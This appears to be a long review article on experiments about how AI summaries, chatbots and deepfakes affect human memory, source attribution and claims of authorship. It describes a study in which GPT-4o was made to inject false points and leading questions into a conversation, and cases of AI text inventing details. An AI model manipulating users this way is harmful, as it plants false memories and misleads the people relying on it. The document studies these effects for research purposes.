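Two short animations, two models and one prompt are too few to establish a general error rate for AI summaries, and a newer model might do much better. For memory, the kind of mistake is more interesting than the rate. Leaving out the collision is the most dramatic error, but inventing a second pedestrian bears more directly on false memory because it gives the reader a false detail to remember.

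In the second part, people watched one of two clips, in which a car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign, as in the 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns. They came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of the clip and answered 12 questions with two options each. The researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-generated text to name the wrong sign. They told some readers that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had.

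Of the 331 people who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. Those whose summary named the right sign chose it 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong one. People still remembered some of the clip, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or night.

These figures are close to the 75% and 41% from 1978. The timing favored the false information. According to SmarterArticles, misleading information in the earlier work did more harm just before the test than straight after the event, and the new participants read their summaries a day or two after the clip, just before the test. So there is no sign here that text from an AI is unusually powerful or weak, and it seems to act like any other misleading text.

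### How many memories did the summaries change?

The 55% of misled readers who answered wrongly did not necessarily all have a false memory. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and nobody chose a sign because the summary named the other one, the difference between 83.6% and 44.8% means that about 39 people in every 100 gave an answer that depended on which summary they read. Another 45 would have been right with either summary, and 16 wrong with either.

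Even those 39 may not have remembered the sign in the first place. Both summaries named a sign, so the accurate one gave the answer to people who hadn't noticed the sign in the clip, and its readers did better than they would have from memory alone. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the help from the accurate summary with the harm from the other.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection to the original experiment also applies here, because the test offered the suggested sign as one of its two answers. A source test would have helped by asking participants where they remembered seeing the sign. Sim, Eiger and Kohno's finding that a wrong summary makes people worse witnesses is serious, but "memory" in their title covers several different things.

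According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), people made the same errors whether they thought an AI or a person had written the summary, and regardless of how much they trusted AI or how familiar they were with it. This is weak evidence that they were not simply deferring to the summary. If they had been, those who trusted AI more should have followed the AI summary more often. But the text was plausible and about a minor detail, so perhaps even sceptics saw no reason to doubt it.

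Organizations that use AI summaries often rely on a person to catch the mistakes. Sim, Eiger and Kohno point out that this may fail because the mistakes can distort the checker's memory. For example, a police officer who reads a draft report a day after an incident may find that it matches her memory only because reading it changed what she remembers.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, found a similar effect with a police report. In their study, 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Participants had only read about the incident, so they had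 to keep two written accounts apart, which should be harder than telling a written account from an event they had watched.

### Writing a statement with GPT

Unlike the researchers in the experiments so far, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) planted no false details in *Tell Me What I Missed*, and they let people use a chatbot more or less as they would at home. They showed 28 people a 36-second security video in which a person in a helmet enters a convenience store, people collapse and a yellow liquid spills on the floor. The video is confusing, and no weapon is clearly visible. Fifteen minutes later, participants used GPT-4 to write a witness statement. After another hour, they answered 50 questions about the video with yes, no or unsure.

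GPT-4 had no special instructions for 13 participants. For the other 15, the researchers gave it a prompt based on a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. With this prompt, GPT-4 asked about things the participant had already mentioned and avoided leading questions. If someone mentioned a vehicle, for example, it could ask what color the vehicle was but not whether it was red.

The guided group answered 24.20 questions correctly on average and the default group 24.23. Zhou and colleagues describe the two versions as equivalent, which is too strong because the groups were small and scores varied a good deal, so the true difference could be about three questions in either direction. No group wrote a statement without AI, so the scores can't show whether GPT-4 helped, harmed or had no effect.

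The guided group judged the intruder more favorably than the default group, with average scores of 10.00 and 8.15. This was the only statistically significant difference among four measures of how people interpreted the event. Even if the groups did not really differ, there would be a nearly one in five chance that at least one of four independent measures would pass the usual threshold for significance. The result may still be real. An interpretation can change when the facts don't, as Ruth's story about why she hates waiting suggests. But the result needs to be tested in a larger study before it can be treated as a finding.

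In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event clearly also tended to score higher on the test. In the default group, people who felt this way tended to think GPT's output was accurate, whether or not it was. Zhou and colleagues contrast the two groups, but finding a significant correlation among 15 people and not among 13 doesn't show that the correlation differs between the groups.

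A study of 28 people is better suited to showing how people use a chatbot. Some participants handed in a statement written entirely by GPT, others wrote their own and asked GPT to tidy up the language, and others did something in between. One participant in the guided group said the questions about clothes and shelves brought up things he would otherwise have left out. Another appreciated that GPT didn't ask about things that weren't there.

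The second participant also gave an example of an improvement in her statement. She might at first have written that it was possible a person fell, but after GPT's questions she wrote "a person wearing black pants fell". The detail could be a real memory that the question helped her recall, or a guess she made because the question needed an answer. In either case, she dropped the word "possible" without being asked to. Zhou and colleagues didn't check such additions against the video.

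Careful instructions don't always prevent misleading questions, either. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a participant asks GPT to add that blood or water was coming from the robber's body. One of GPT's guiding questions then asks what happened to the man "after he was killed", though the video shows no blood or visible violence. Unless the participant had already written that the man died, GPT's question introduced an unsupported detail, like the misleading questions about the car, but without any instruction to do so.

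### A chatbot that only asks

The simplest program, ChatCharlie, produced the most encouraging result. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested whether witnesses remember more later if they give a brief account straight away. Police in England and Wales try to collect these accounts at the scene, but an officer isn't always free. ChatCharlie is a scripted chatbot that doesn't use a large language model. It asks witnesses a fixed series of questions like those an officer would ask, and stores their typed answers without commenting on whether they are right.

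Ninety people watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery in which two men run out, chased by the shopkeeper. Within ten minutes, 30 gave a first account to ChatCharlie and 30 gave one to a person. The other 30 gave none. A week later, the same interviewer questioned everyone face to face, and the researchers checked each detail against the video. They counted a detail as an error if the witness got part of it wrong, such as the color of a jacket, and as a confabulation if it wasn't in the video at all.

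| First account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Confabulations | Share of details that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

People who had given a first account recalled much more a week later. The ChatCharlie group reported about 50% more correct details than people who had given no first account, with no reliable increase in errors. Dando and Adam attribute this to practice, because a new memory is fragile and recalling an event soon afterwards helps to stabilize it.

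They also write that both kinds of first account reduced confabulations, but in the averages they list, people who gave no first account confabulated least. Every group averaged fewer than two confabulations per person, so this hardly affects the main result. But the experiment is evidence only that an early account helps people remember more, not that it protects them from inventing things.

Dando and Adam also asked participants how confident they were that their details were correct, and their confidence didn't predict their accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that treats a confident yes as a sign of a memory.

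The ChatCharlie group did no better than the group that talked to a person, and the difference of about four details wasn't reliable. Early recall helped, and the same questions on paper might have worked too. The experiment didn't test the effects of misinformation, since no participant received any.

### What separates help from harm

The comparisons within each experiment suggest that a difference in sophistication does not explain why ChatCharlie helped and the GPT-4 interviewer did harm.

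| What differed between the groups | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A false detail or a true one in a summary | Sim, Eiger and Kohno | 44.8% or 83.6% right about the sign |
| Replies that backed the false details, or no replies | Chan and colleagues | 36.4% or 26.8% of false details accepted |
| An early account or none | Dando and Adam | 52 to 57 correct details, or 38 |
| A scripted chatbot or an online form | Chan and colleagues | No reliable difference |
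| A chatbot or a person taking the first account | Dando and Adam | No reliable difference in correct details |
| An AI or a person named as the author | Sim, Eiger and Kohno | No difference |

The experiments in the bottom three rows varied only whether people were dealing with a machine, or thought they were, and this made little difference in all three. Groups of 30 or 50 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the results seem to depend mainly on whether the witness receives a false detail and whether anyone then confirms it.

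It is safest to ask a witness only about things she has already mentioned and not to tell her whether her answers are right. The police protocols behind ChatCharlie and the guided version of GPT-4 are designed to do roughly this. Even a neutral question can do harm if it is about something she never noticed, because she may feel that she ought to have an answer, as people did when an interviewer insisted on knowing where a man was bleeding.

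The kind of program still matters. ChatCharlie can mislead a witness only if someone writes a misleading question into its script, and a colleague could read the whole script in a few minutes beforehand. A generative chatbot writes new text each time, so it can invent a pedestrian in a summary or a death in a follow-up question without anybody intending it, and no one can check in advance everything it will write. The main risk is that a machine can produce false details for a great many people, one at a time and in private. There is little evidence that people remember a machine's false details better than a person's.

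Ruth's chatbot behaved like both kinds of interviewer within a few lines. It first asked where her father was, which left the answer to her. If it had accepted that she wasn't sure, she would have ended the evening with a gap in her memory. Instead it supplied an answer, as the misleading questions about the robbery did, but it qualified that answer with "may have", which the police chatbot never did.

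She also can't expect the benefit that ChatCharlie's witnesses had. They gave their accounts within ten minutes, when there was still a lot to preserve, but she began more than thirty years after the event. If recalling a scene makes it easier to recall again, then repeating her current version should make that version easier to recall, including the father on the shore.

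## Do people later mistake what an AI told them for something they read, saw or knew?

People also ask chatbots about things that no witness could settle, such as what psychologists have found. Suppose Ruth's chatbot tells her that adults who hate waiting were often left alone as children, a finding invented for this example. A year later, she tells her sister she read it in a magazine. She has given the chatbot's claim a better source than it had, though her memories of her own past haven't changed.

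Someone who wants to spread a falsehood could exploit this kind of error. Flam reports in *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it* that, according to Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, nobody has to build a fake newspaper website if they can convince people that they once read something in the real newspaper, because people rarely question their own memory.

### An article and a chat about it

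Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, came closest to testing this. They had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, they randomly assigned participants to five groups of 36. One group did nothing further with the article. Two groups read a summary of it by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and two groups discussed it with GPT-4o. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got one that mixed false points with true ones.

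All participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten were about real points and five were about false ones (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Participants could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence in each answer.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points of any group and recognized the fewest true ones. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned blog post about the experiment, reports that their rate of false memories was 2.92 times that of the group with no follow-up. That ratio is hard to interpret without the comparison group's rate. The misled group would have accepted about 0.9 of the five false points on average if the comparison group accepted 0.3, but nearly three if the comparison group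 accepted one.

The misleading summary had a smaller effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that it also increased false memories, but according to Hedrih the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

The misleading chat also left people less sure of the true points than the honest groups were, and less sure of their memories overall than any other group that had used AI. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, the police chatbot's witnesses seemed surer of their false memories than the control group. The difference makes sense, because the police chatbot kept telling people they were right, while the misleading one kept bringing up things they hadn't read, which may well have made them lose track of what the article said. Their low confidence also suggests that many of the false answers were closer to guesses than to clear memories of reading a sentence.

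### What the conversation adds

In the blog post's example of the misleading chatbot's technique, a user who had read about shoplifting mentioned regulation. The chatbot replied that the government's security grants for small shops were rumored to be a pretext for funding surveillance, then asked what the user thought about balancing security and privacy. That question is hard to answer without taking the rumor for granted, at least briefly. Loftus's question about the Datsun at the stop sign worked the same way.

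A user who answers also has to write about the false point in her own words, and people usually recognize things they have produced better than things they have only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Zindulka and colleagues note that producing something can make its source harder to remember when it closely resembles someone else's material. A chat could therefore make a false point more memorable without making its source easier to remember.

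But the chat might have done more harm than the summary simply because people spent more time and attention on the false points. A conversation can take longer than reading a summary, and it can return to the same falsehood several times or spend a whole exchange on one point. The researchers could have tested this by giving another group a transcript of someone else's chat to read.

The groups were also small. In a simple comparison of two groups of 36, a difference has to be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the misleading summary had a real effect of 0.37 standard deviations, the average size of the illusory truth effect, the difference would fall short of significance in about two out of three such experiments. The summary result is therefore weak evidence that false text is harmless. The evidence that the chat did harm is stronger, but the size of that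 harm is uncertain.

The MIT Media Lab, summarizing three of its experiments, states that misleading chatbots produced more false recollections than "traditional text-based misinformation". But that text was an AI-written summary, so the experiment compared two ways of using the same model. The lab also calls AI's capacity to distort memory "unprecedented", but none of the three experiments compared an AI with a person trying to do the same.

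### A yes that may be reasonable

This experiment's question was better suited to detecting source errors than the robbery experiment's. Participants had to say whether a point had been in the article, so anyone who said yes to a false point mistook something only the AI had told them for part of the article.

They may have had a good reason, however. A summary is supposed to report what is in an article, so a reader who clearly remembers a point from the summary but not from the article can sensibly conclude that it was in the article and that she has forgotten it. She would be wrong because the summary was dishonest, not because her memory failed. The same could be true of some people who chatted about the article, although a chatbot that passes on "rumors" isn't presenting them as part of the article.

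People took the test straight after the chat, when they could hardly have forgotten that they had been talking to a chatbot. Ruth's error about the magazine depends on that kind of forgetting. A test a month later might show more misattribution, because people would have forgotten details of the conversation and perhaps also their reasons for doubting it, as in the sleeper effect. But they might also have forgotten the false points themselves.

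### Pictures that change between viewings

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, tested AI-edited images and AI-generated videos without any conversation. The 200 participants saw 24 pictures, did an unrelated task, and then saw a second set. One group of 50 saw the same pictures again. The others saw AI-edited versions, or AI-generated videos made from either the original or the edited pictures. The edits changed what the pictures meant, for example by adding soldiers to a scene or removing visible effects of climate change.

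People who saw videos of the edited pictures reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as a control group that saw the originals twice. They were also 1.19 times as confident in those false memories. In the video group, 45.3% of reported memories about edits to human figures were false. Edits to the surroundings produced fewer false memories but the largest relative increase, at 2.2 times the control group's rate. Older participants were slightly more susceptible, and no other trait the researchers examined made a reliable difference.

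As with the traffic summaries, the ratio doesn't isolate the harm, because the control group saw the correct pictures a second time. The effect is still large for a single viewing, and the source monitoring framework predicts something like it. An edited picture shares nearly all its features with the original, which leaves a person very little basis for telling them apart.

This could happen to Ruth without a chatbot. Suppose she scans an old photograph of the lake, and a photo-editing app removes a small figure on the jetty as background clutter. The figure was her father, tying up the boat. The edited picture would look like evidence that he wasn't there that afternoon.

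### Invented scandals in print and on video

Researchers use false news stories to test for another error, in which people think they already knew about something they have only just been told. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make fake recordings of Irish politicians with easily available online tools.

In an online experiment, 443 people saw a true story about the prime minister, an invented scandal about Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald, and a true story about whichever of the two was not in the scandal. The scandal appeared as text, synthetic audio or a deepfake video, in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event.

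*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people claimed to remember a fabricated scandal after reading about it, 14% after hearing or watching a fake made with free tools, and 25% after watching one made with a paid service. They had all encountered the story only moments earlier, so those who claimed to remember it may have mistaken that recent familiarity for having seen it in the news. Others may have been thinking of a similar real story or may not have wanted to seem uninformed.

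These rates suggest that recordings, especially well-made ones, plant more false memories than text. Murphy and colleagues conclude more cautiously that deepfakes weren't consistently more effective than simple text. Their conclusion also covers voting intentions, which fell after some versions of the Harris story and didn't change after the McDonald story.

The false memories also seem to have been easy to undo. When the researchers asked whether any of the stories were fake, between 76% and 78% of participants picked out the invented ones, although a third also picked a true one. After explaining the deception, the researchers followed up with 300 people and found no lasting changes in belief or memory.

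Murphy and colleagues designed their experiment to compare deepfakes with plain text, although a news report by Yildirim (2026), *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, describes the text versions as AI-generated. The experiment doesn't show whether a false story written by an AI is more memorable than one written by a person.

### Whether AI material does more than ordinary falsehoods

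*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found 22 relevant papers among 2,004 published up to April 2024. The results were mostly inconclusive about whether deepfakes have effects that other misinformation doesn't, and many of the experiments didn't compare deepfakes with another kind of misinformation, such as text. Without that comparison, an experiment can show that a fake video misleads people, but not that the video format made a difference.

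Ching and colleagues found the same problem in older research on doctored photographs. Kimberley Wade and her team used a fake photograph to give people false memories of a childhood balloon ride, but later researchers found that photographs were no better than written descriptions at producing false memories. They reasoned that reading a description makes people process the event more deeply. If that is right, the chat may have had a stronger effect than the summary because it gave people more to do, and a vivid video that people only watch may have no such advantage.

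Most direct comparisons have found similar results. *Deepfake false memories*, an earlier study from Cork, gave 682 people fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Some participants reported false memories after the deepfakes, but video had no consistent advantage over the other formats. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports that people found political deepfakes made with a professional actor about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. Murphy worked on both the scandal experiment and the review, so the findings aren't all independent, but Barari and colleagues are a separate group.

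Telling people who wrote a text doesn't seem to matter much either. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. So far, there is little evidence that AI-made text or video causes more false memories than ordinary text does. The main exception is the misleading chat, but that evidence comes from one small experiment.

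### Asking where a fact came from

These experiments don't show what Ruth would say if her sister asked where she had learned about children left alone. To find that out, researchers would have to plant a false claim through an AI, wait, and then ask the people who accepted it where they learned it. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment like this on facts.

Researchers already give source tests like this to people they have misled about pictures. In *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement*, participants could attribute each answer to the pictures, the misleading sentences, both, or a guess. A false memory counted as robust only if the participant attributed the false detail to the pictures or to both.

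People who had read an article and used a chatbot would be asked whether each point came from the article, the AI, both, a guess, or something they already knew. Their answers could change how we interpret the results of *Slip Through the Chat*. In an invented example, researchers present 100 false points to people who read a misleading summary and 100 to people who had a misleading chat.

| Where people say they got the false point | After the summary | After the chat |
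|---|---|---|
| The article, or both the article and the AI | 18 | 12 |
| "I already knew that" | 2 | 3 |
| The AI only | 6 | 24 |
| A guess | 4 | 6 |
| Total accepted | 30 | 45 |

In this example, the chat misleads people more often than the summary does, as it did in the real experiment, but only 15 of its 45 false points are source misattributions, compared with 20 of the summary's 30. Most of the other errors after the chat come from people who remember that the AI told them and believe it. The real figures could just as easily show the chat causing more misattributions as well as more errors.

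"I already knew that" is the hardest answer to score. Most people can't say where they learned the capital of Australia, and forgetting the source of a fact is normal and usually harmless. It becomes a misattribution when someone learns a claim from a chatbot and later believes she already knew it. This is hard to establish even when the claim is false, because she may have come across the same falsehood somewhere else.

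The closest evidence on whether people remember that information came from an AI is a by-product of a study with a different aim. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an online experiment in which some people read texts labelled as coming from an AI and others read texts without a source. Later, 58.5% of those who had seen the label said that the text had no source. Of the 159 who said it had one, 135 correctly named ChatGPT or AI in general, which is only about 35% of everyone who saw the label.

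Many of them may never have noticed the label, so this may be a failure of attention more than memory. It also differs from misattribution, since only one of the 159 named a wrong source, a university. The experiment doesn't apply directly to Ruth, who can't overlook that she is talking to a chatbot. It is more relevant to AI text in search results or on websites. Someone who never notices that an AI wrote a passage can't remember that later, and can only infer a source if asked for one.

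People may also fail to notice how much an AI has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants used AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they reported. The finding concerns decisions rather than memory, but someone who thinks she ignored the summary has no reason to name it when asked where she got her opinion.

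## Do people forget which ideas were theirs and which came from the AI?

Ruth may come to believe that she worked out for herself that her dislike of waiting goes back to the lake, when the chatbot made that connection. Psychologists call this error unconscious plagiarism and have studied it between people since 1989. The first systematic test with a chatbot seems to date from 2026.

### Taking credit for other people's ideas

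In the original experiment, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four take turns naming things such as sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals. According to an article from SMU, a university in Texas, each person gave four examples per category and later tried to write down their own. They then had to come up with examples that nobody had given. According to a passage quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of participants listed at least one of someone else's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new.

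These figures count people rather than answers, so they make the error look more common than it is. Each person had 16 examples to recall, and if 8% of the answers were someone else's, about three-quarters of people would make at least one mistake. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) gives the error rate for the new examples as 9%.

Some of these errors are probably guesses that happen to match someone else's answer. Someone who has forgotten which sports she named may write down football, which another member of the group is likely to have said. When Brown and Murphy gave the memory test to people who had never taken part in the first stage, those people made many "errors" too. Lange and Hollins (2017), in *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, simulated people who only guessed common answers. The simulation came close to the real number of source errors but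 not to the number of correct answers, so guessing alone can't explain how people perform on these tests.

In *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, a 1993 paper, people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles. They plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants, but the task was also different, so this doesn't show that people claim a machine's answers more readily than a person's.

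### Improving someone else's idea

People who plagiarize an idea outside the laboratory have usually thought about it for a while, so Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect of the University of Plymouth added a stage in which participants did something with the ideas they had heard. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, by Stark, Perfect and Newstead, participants imagined and rated a quarter of their group's ideas, improved another quarter, heard another quarter again and did nothing with the rest. Improving an idea led people to claim it as their own up to three times as often. When the researchers offered money for avoiding plagiarism, 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody earned the reward.

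Improving an idea adds detail, which might make it seem more familiar or personal. Stark and Perfect (2006) tested this in *Elaboration inflation* by having some participants imagine ideas that another participant had already improved. A week later, these participants were no more likely to claim the ideas as their own. Only people who had improved the ideas themselves claimed them at a high rate.

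Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked whether people claim ideas they have improved as their own because they adapted them to their own lives. Students in groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paperclip and a button. They then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas, either for their own use or for an older adult's. A week later, they tried to list only their own ideas. The table shows the averages for the 27 students in the first of two experiments. Each row covers 16 ideas, four of them the student's own.

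| What students did with the ideas | Own ideas recalled, out of 4 | Other people's ideas claimed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.41 | 0.26 |
| Imagined them | 2.81 | 0.50 |
| Improved them for themselves | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| Improved them for an older adult | 2.37 | 1.35 |

It made no difference whom the improvements were for. In both cases, more than a third of the improved ideas that students listed as their own were someone else's. The second experiment, about university and city life, gave a similar result, with 1.59 claimed ideas after improvement and 0.62 without.

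Perfect and Stark explain this with the source monitoring framework. Improving an idea takes the same kind of thinking as having one, so it leaves similar traces, which people later take as a sign that the idea was theirs. A mental picture leaves visual traces, which are easier to tell apart from the effort of inventing something. So picturing her father on the shore could make Ruth think she saw him leave, while developing the explanation of why she hates waiting could make her think she came up with it.

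Effort alone may lead people to claim ideas that weren't theirs. In *The Eureka Error* (2007), Preston and Wegner had pairs take turns solving anagrams while doing something unrelated, such as squeezing a handgrip. People claimed more of their partner's answers when they had been straining during the problem and relaxed as the answer appeared. Someone who has puzzled over her own feelings for an hour before a chatbot offers an explanation may similarly mistake that explanation for her own.

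Repeated improvement has a larger effect. Perfect and Stark report that in a 2008 experiment, people who improved ideas twice wrongly claimed up to 13 times as many ideas as people normally do. The multiple is so large partly because people rarely claim ideas they have left alone. In a 2007 experiment, people claimed 8.8% of the ideas they had improved, compared with 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had only heard again. The effect also appeared on a test that asked people where each idea came from, and it grew with time. Repeatedly imagining an idea didn't increase plagiarism.

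People also credit their own ideas to others. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked pairs to recall their own answers and their partner's. After a week, participants credited about 17% of their own ideas to their partner and 22% of their partner's to themselves, but the difference wasn't reliable. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed other people's, except that the pattern reversed for ideas they had improved.

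### The same question with a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues gave 184 adults in Britain and the United States eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or share out the work on a group essay. Participants came up with five ideas of one to three words for each problem, working alone on half the problems and with a chatbot on the other half. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Participants then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again half alone and half with the chatbot, which produced all four combinations of who supplied the idea and who wrote the sentence.

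About six days later, participants took the source test, which mixed their 40 sentences with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they labeled first the idea and then the wording as "on my own" or "with AI support". Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct | Confidence about the idea's source, 0 to 100 |
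|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |

The percentages are statistical estimates for a typical participant. Across all answers, participants correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences.

Zindulka and colleagues also express the drop from 92.4% to 37.7% as a 95% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which fell from about 12 to about 0.6. This doesn't mean that 95% of the memories were lost.

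### Why 37.7% is more than forgetting

The question had two possible answers, so someone guessing at random would be right about half the time, and someone who remembered even a few sources would do better. People scored 37.7%, so when they didn't remember the source, they must have chosen the wrong answer more often than the right one, which here means saying that the chatbot's idea was theirs. Failure to recognize the sentences can't explain this score, since people recognized 97.3% of the ones in this group.

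Converting the results to the share of ideas that people said they came up with themselves makes the bias easier to see.

| | Wrote the sentence alone | Wrote it with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Came up with the idea alone | 92% | 64% |
| Got the idea with the chatbot | 62% | 21% |

If people had answered purely from memory of where the idea came from, the top row would be near 100%, the bottom row near 0%, and the columns would be the same. Instead, who wrote the sentence changed the answers by 28 to 42 percentage points, almost as much as the 30 to 43 points for who had the idea. Vanity alone doesn't explain the errors, because people also credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas when it had helped with the wording.

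The test may have encouraged this, because it showed participants the sentence but never the original idea. Someone who recognized a sentence as hers but had forgotten where the idea came from could reasonably infer that the idea was hers too. If the test had shown the few original keywords instead, she might have claimed fewer of the chatbot's ideas.

### Separating memory from guessing

Zindulka and colleagues separated memory from lucky guesses with a model that treats each answer as a series of steps. First, the person either recognizes the item or doesn't. If she recognizes it, she either remembers its source or guesses. The model uses the pattern of right and wrong answers, including those about new sentences, to estimate how likely each step is.

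According to the model, people recognized 86% of the items they had worked on. They remembered the idea's source for 39% of the items they recognized and guessed for the rest, crediting themselves 57% of the time. They remembered who wrote the sentence in 62% of cases, and when they guessed, they chose the AI 60% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people guess this way because a half-remembered idea feels like their own thought, while a fluent sentence seems like something a chatbot would write.

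Suppose someone recognizes 100 sentences based on the chatbot's ideas. By these estimates, she remembers the source of 39 and correctly guesses "AI" for about 26 of the other 61, which gives her 65 right answers. For 100 of her own ideas, the same calculation gives about 74.

The model fits the average better than it fits each kind of item, because it uses the same memory and guessing rates for all four combinations. If people had remembered the source of 39% of the chatbot ideas they put into their own words, which is the model's average rate, they would have scored at least 39% even if every guess was wrong. They scored 37.7%. So for these ideas, people must have remembered the source less often than average or nearly always claimed the idea when they forgot, and they may well have done both. Zindulka and colleagues acknowledge that the model summarizes average behavior and misses some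 of the variation between items. Separate estimates for the four combinations would show how much of the problem is lost memory and how much is biased guessing.

The model also can't separate remembering a source from working it out from clues. When asked about their strategies, 58% of participants mentioned writing style, such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues point out that participants were correct on 80% to 90% of the sentences, while people usually do little better than chance at spotting AI-written text. That suggests real memory was involved. But people can more easily tell a chatbot's sentence from their own than from a stranger's, so style may have helped more than this comparison implies.

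### Being sure about the wrong source

When AI had been involved, people's confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Their average confidence was 85.2 for ideas they had worked on entirely alone and 80.0 for chatbot ideas that they had elaborated themselves, a drop of about five points. Accuracy fell by about 55 points.

Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people were right about chatbot ideas they had put in their own words. With ideas that were entirely their own, people were about 11 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With the reworded chatbot ideas, the difference was less than one point and wasn't statistically significant. Ruth's certainty that she worked something out would therefore be poor evidence that she did.

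At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, they overestimated their score by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For ideas, participants who gave higher estimates didn't reliably score higher.

### How far the result applies

It is hard to tell from this experiment how often this happens in ordinary life. Participants came up with all their ideas in one session of about 75 minutes, switching between working alone and using the chatbot. Forty short ideas about pension funds and phishing emails are easy to mix up, and nobody had much reason to care whose they were. People remember an explanation of their own childhood more easily, and they may also be more likely to remember when they first heard it.

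The experiment also stopped participants from typing when they worked with the chatbot. They could only paste its text into the answer box and delete parts of it. This kept the two conditions apart, but most people don't use chatbots this way. Someone who only pastes three words may hardly think about them, which would make their origin easier to forget. But people who can rewrite a suggestion as they go may be more likely to claim it as their own.

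Even the answers scored as correct are debatable, because "with AI support" covers many kinds of help. A participant could have typed her own idea into the chat, asked the chatbot to shorten it, and pasted the result. The researchers would count this idea as made with AI and mark her wrong if she said it was hers. Participants could also develop an idea while writing about it. One got the words "Resilient Infrastructure" with the chatbot's help, then wrote alone about buildings, roads and utilities that can withstand floods and heatwaves. When the test asked who came up with the "underlying idea", that participant could fairly have claimed some of the credit.

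The vague label probably raised the overall error rate. But people recognized the AI's part in 79.3% of the ideas they had also elaborated with the chatbot and in only 37.7% of those they had elaborated alone. The label can't easily explain that gap, since people got the ideas in the same way in both cases. Part of the gap, though, may reflect what people really contributed to the ideas as they wrote about them.

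Nobody in the experiment worked with a human partner, so it doesn't show that people lose track of a chatbot's ideas more easily than a person's. The 62% of chatbot ideas that people claimed as their own also can't be compared with the 8.8% in the Plymouth research, because people there had to sort out ideas from a whole group, while the chatbot experiment showed them each sentence and offered only two sources.

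### Putting a chatbot's interpretation into one's own words

People made the most errors when they had put an AI's idea into their own words, which is also what someone does when she takes up a chatbot's interpretation of her life. When Ruth reads that she hates waiting because of the lake, she might reply that this explains why she panics when her husband is late and why she always arrives early at the airport. The chatbot may then ask whether the same thing happens with friends. Each example she adds is an improvement in Stark and Perfect's sense, and she may add more each time she returns to the subject.

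Ruth also supplied the panic and the airports, and only she could have connected them to the explanation. If asked where the explanation came from, she might remember supplying so much of it that she assumes she supplied all of it. One participant in the chatbot experiment judged ideas about ocean plastic to be mostly their own because they knew the topic well. By that reasoning, Ruth would claim almost any idea about her own life, since nobody knows more about it than she does.

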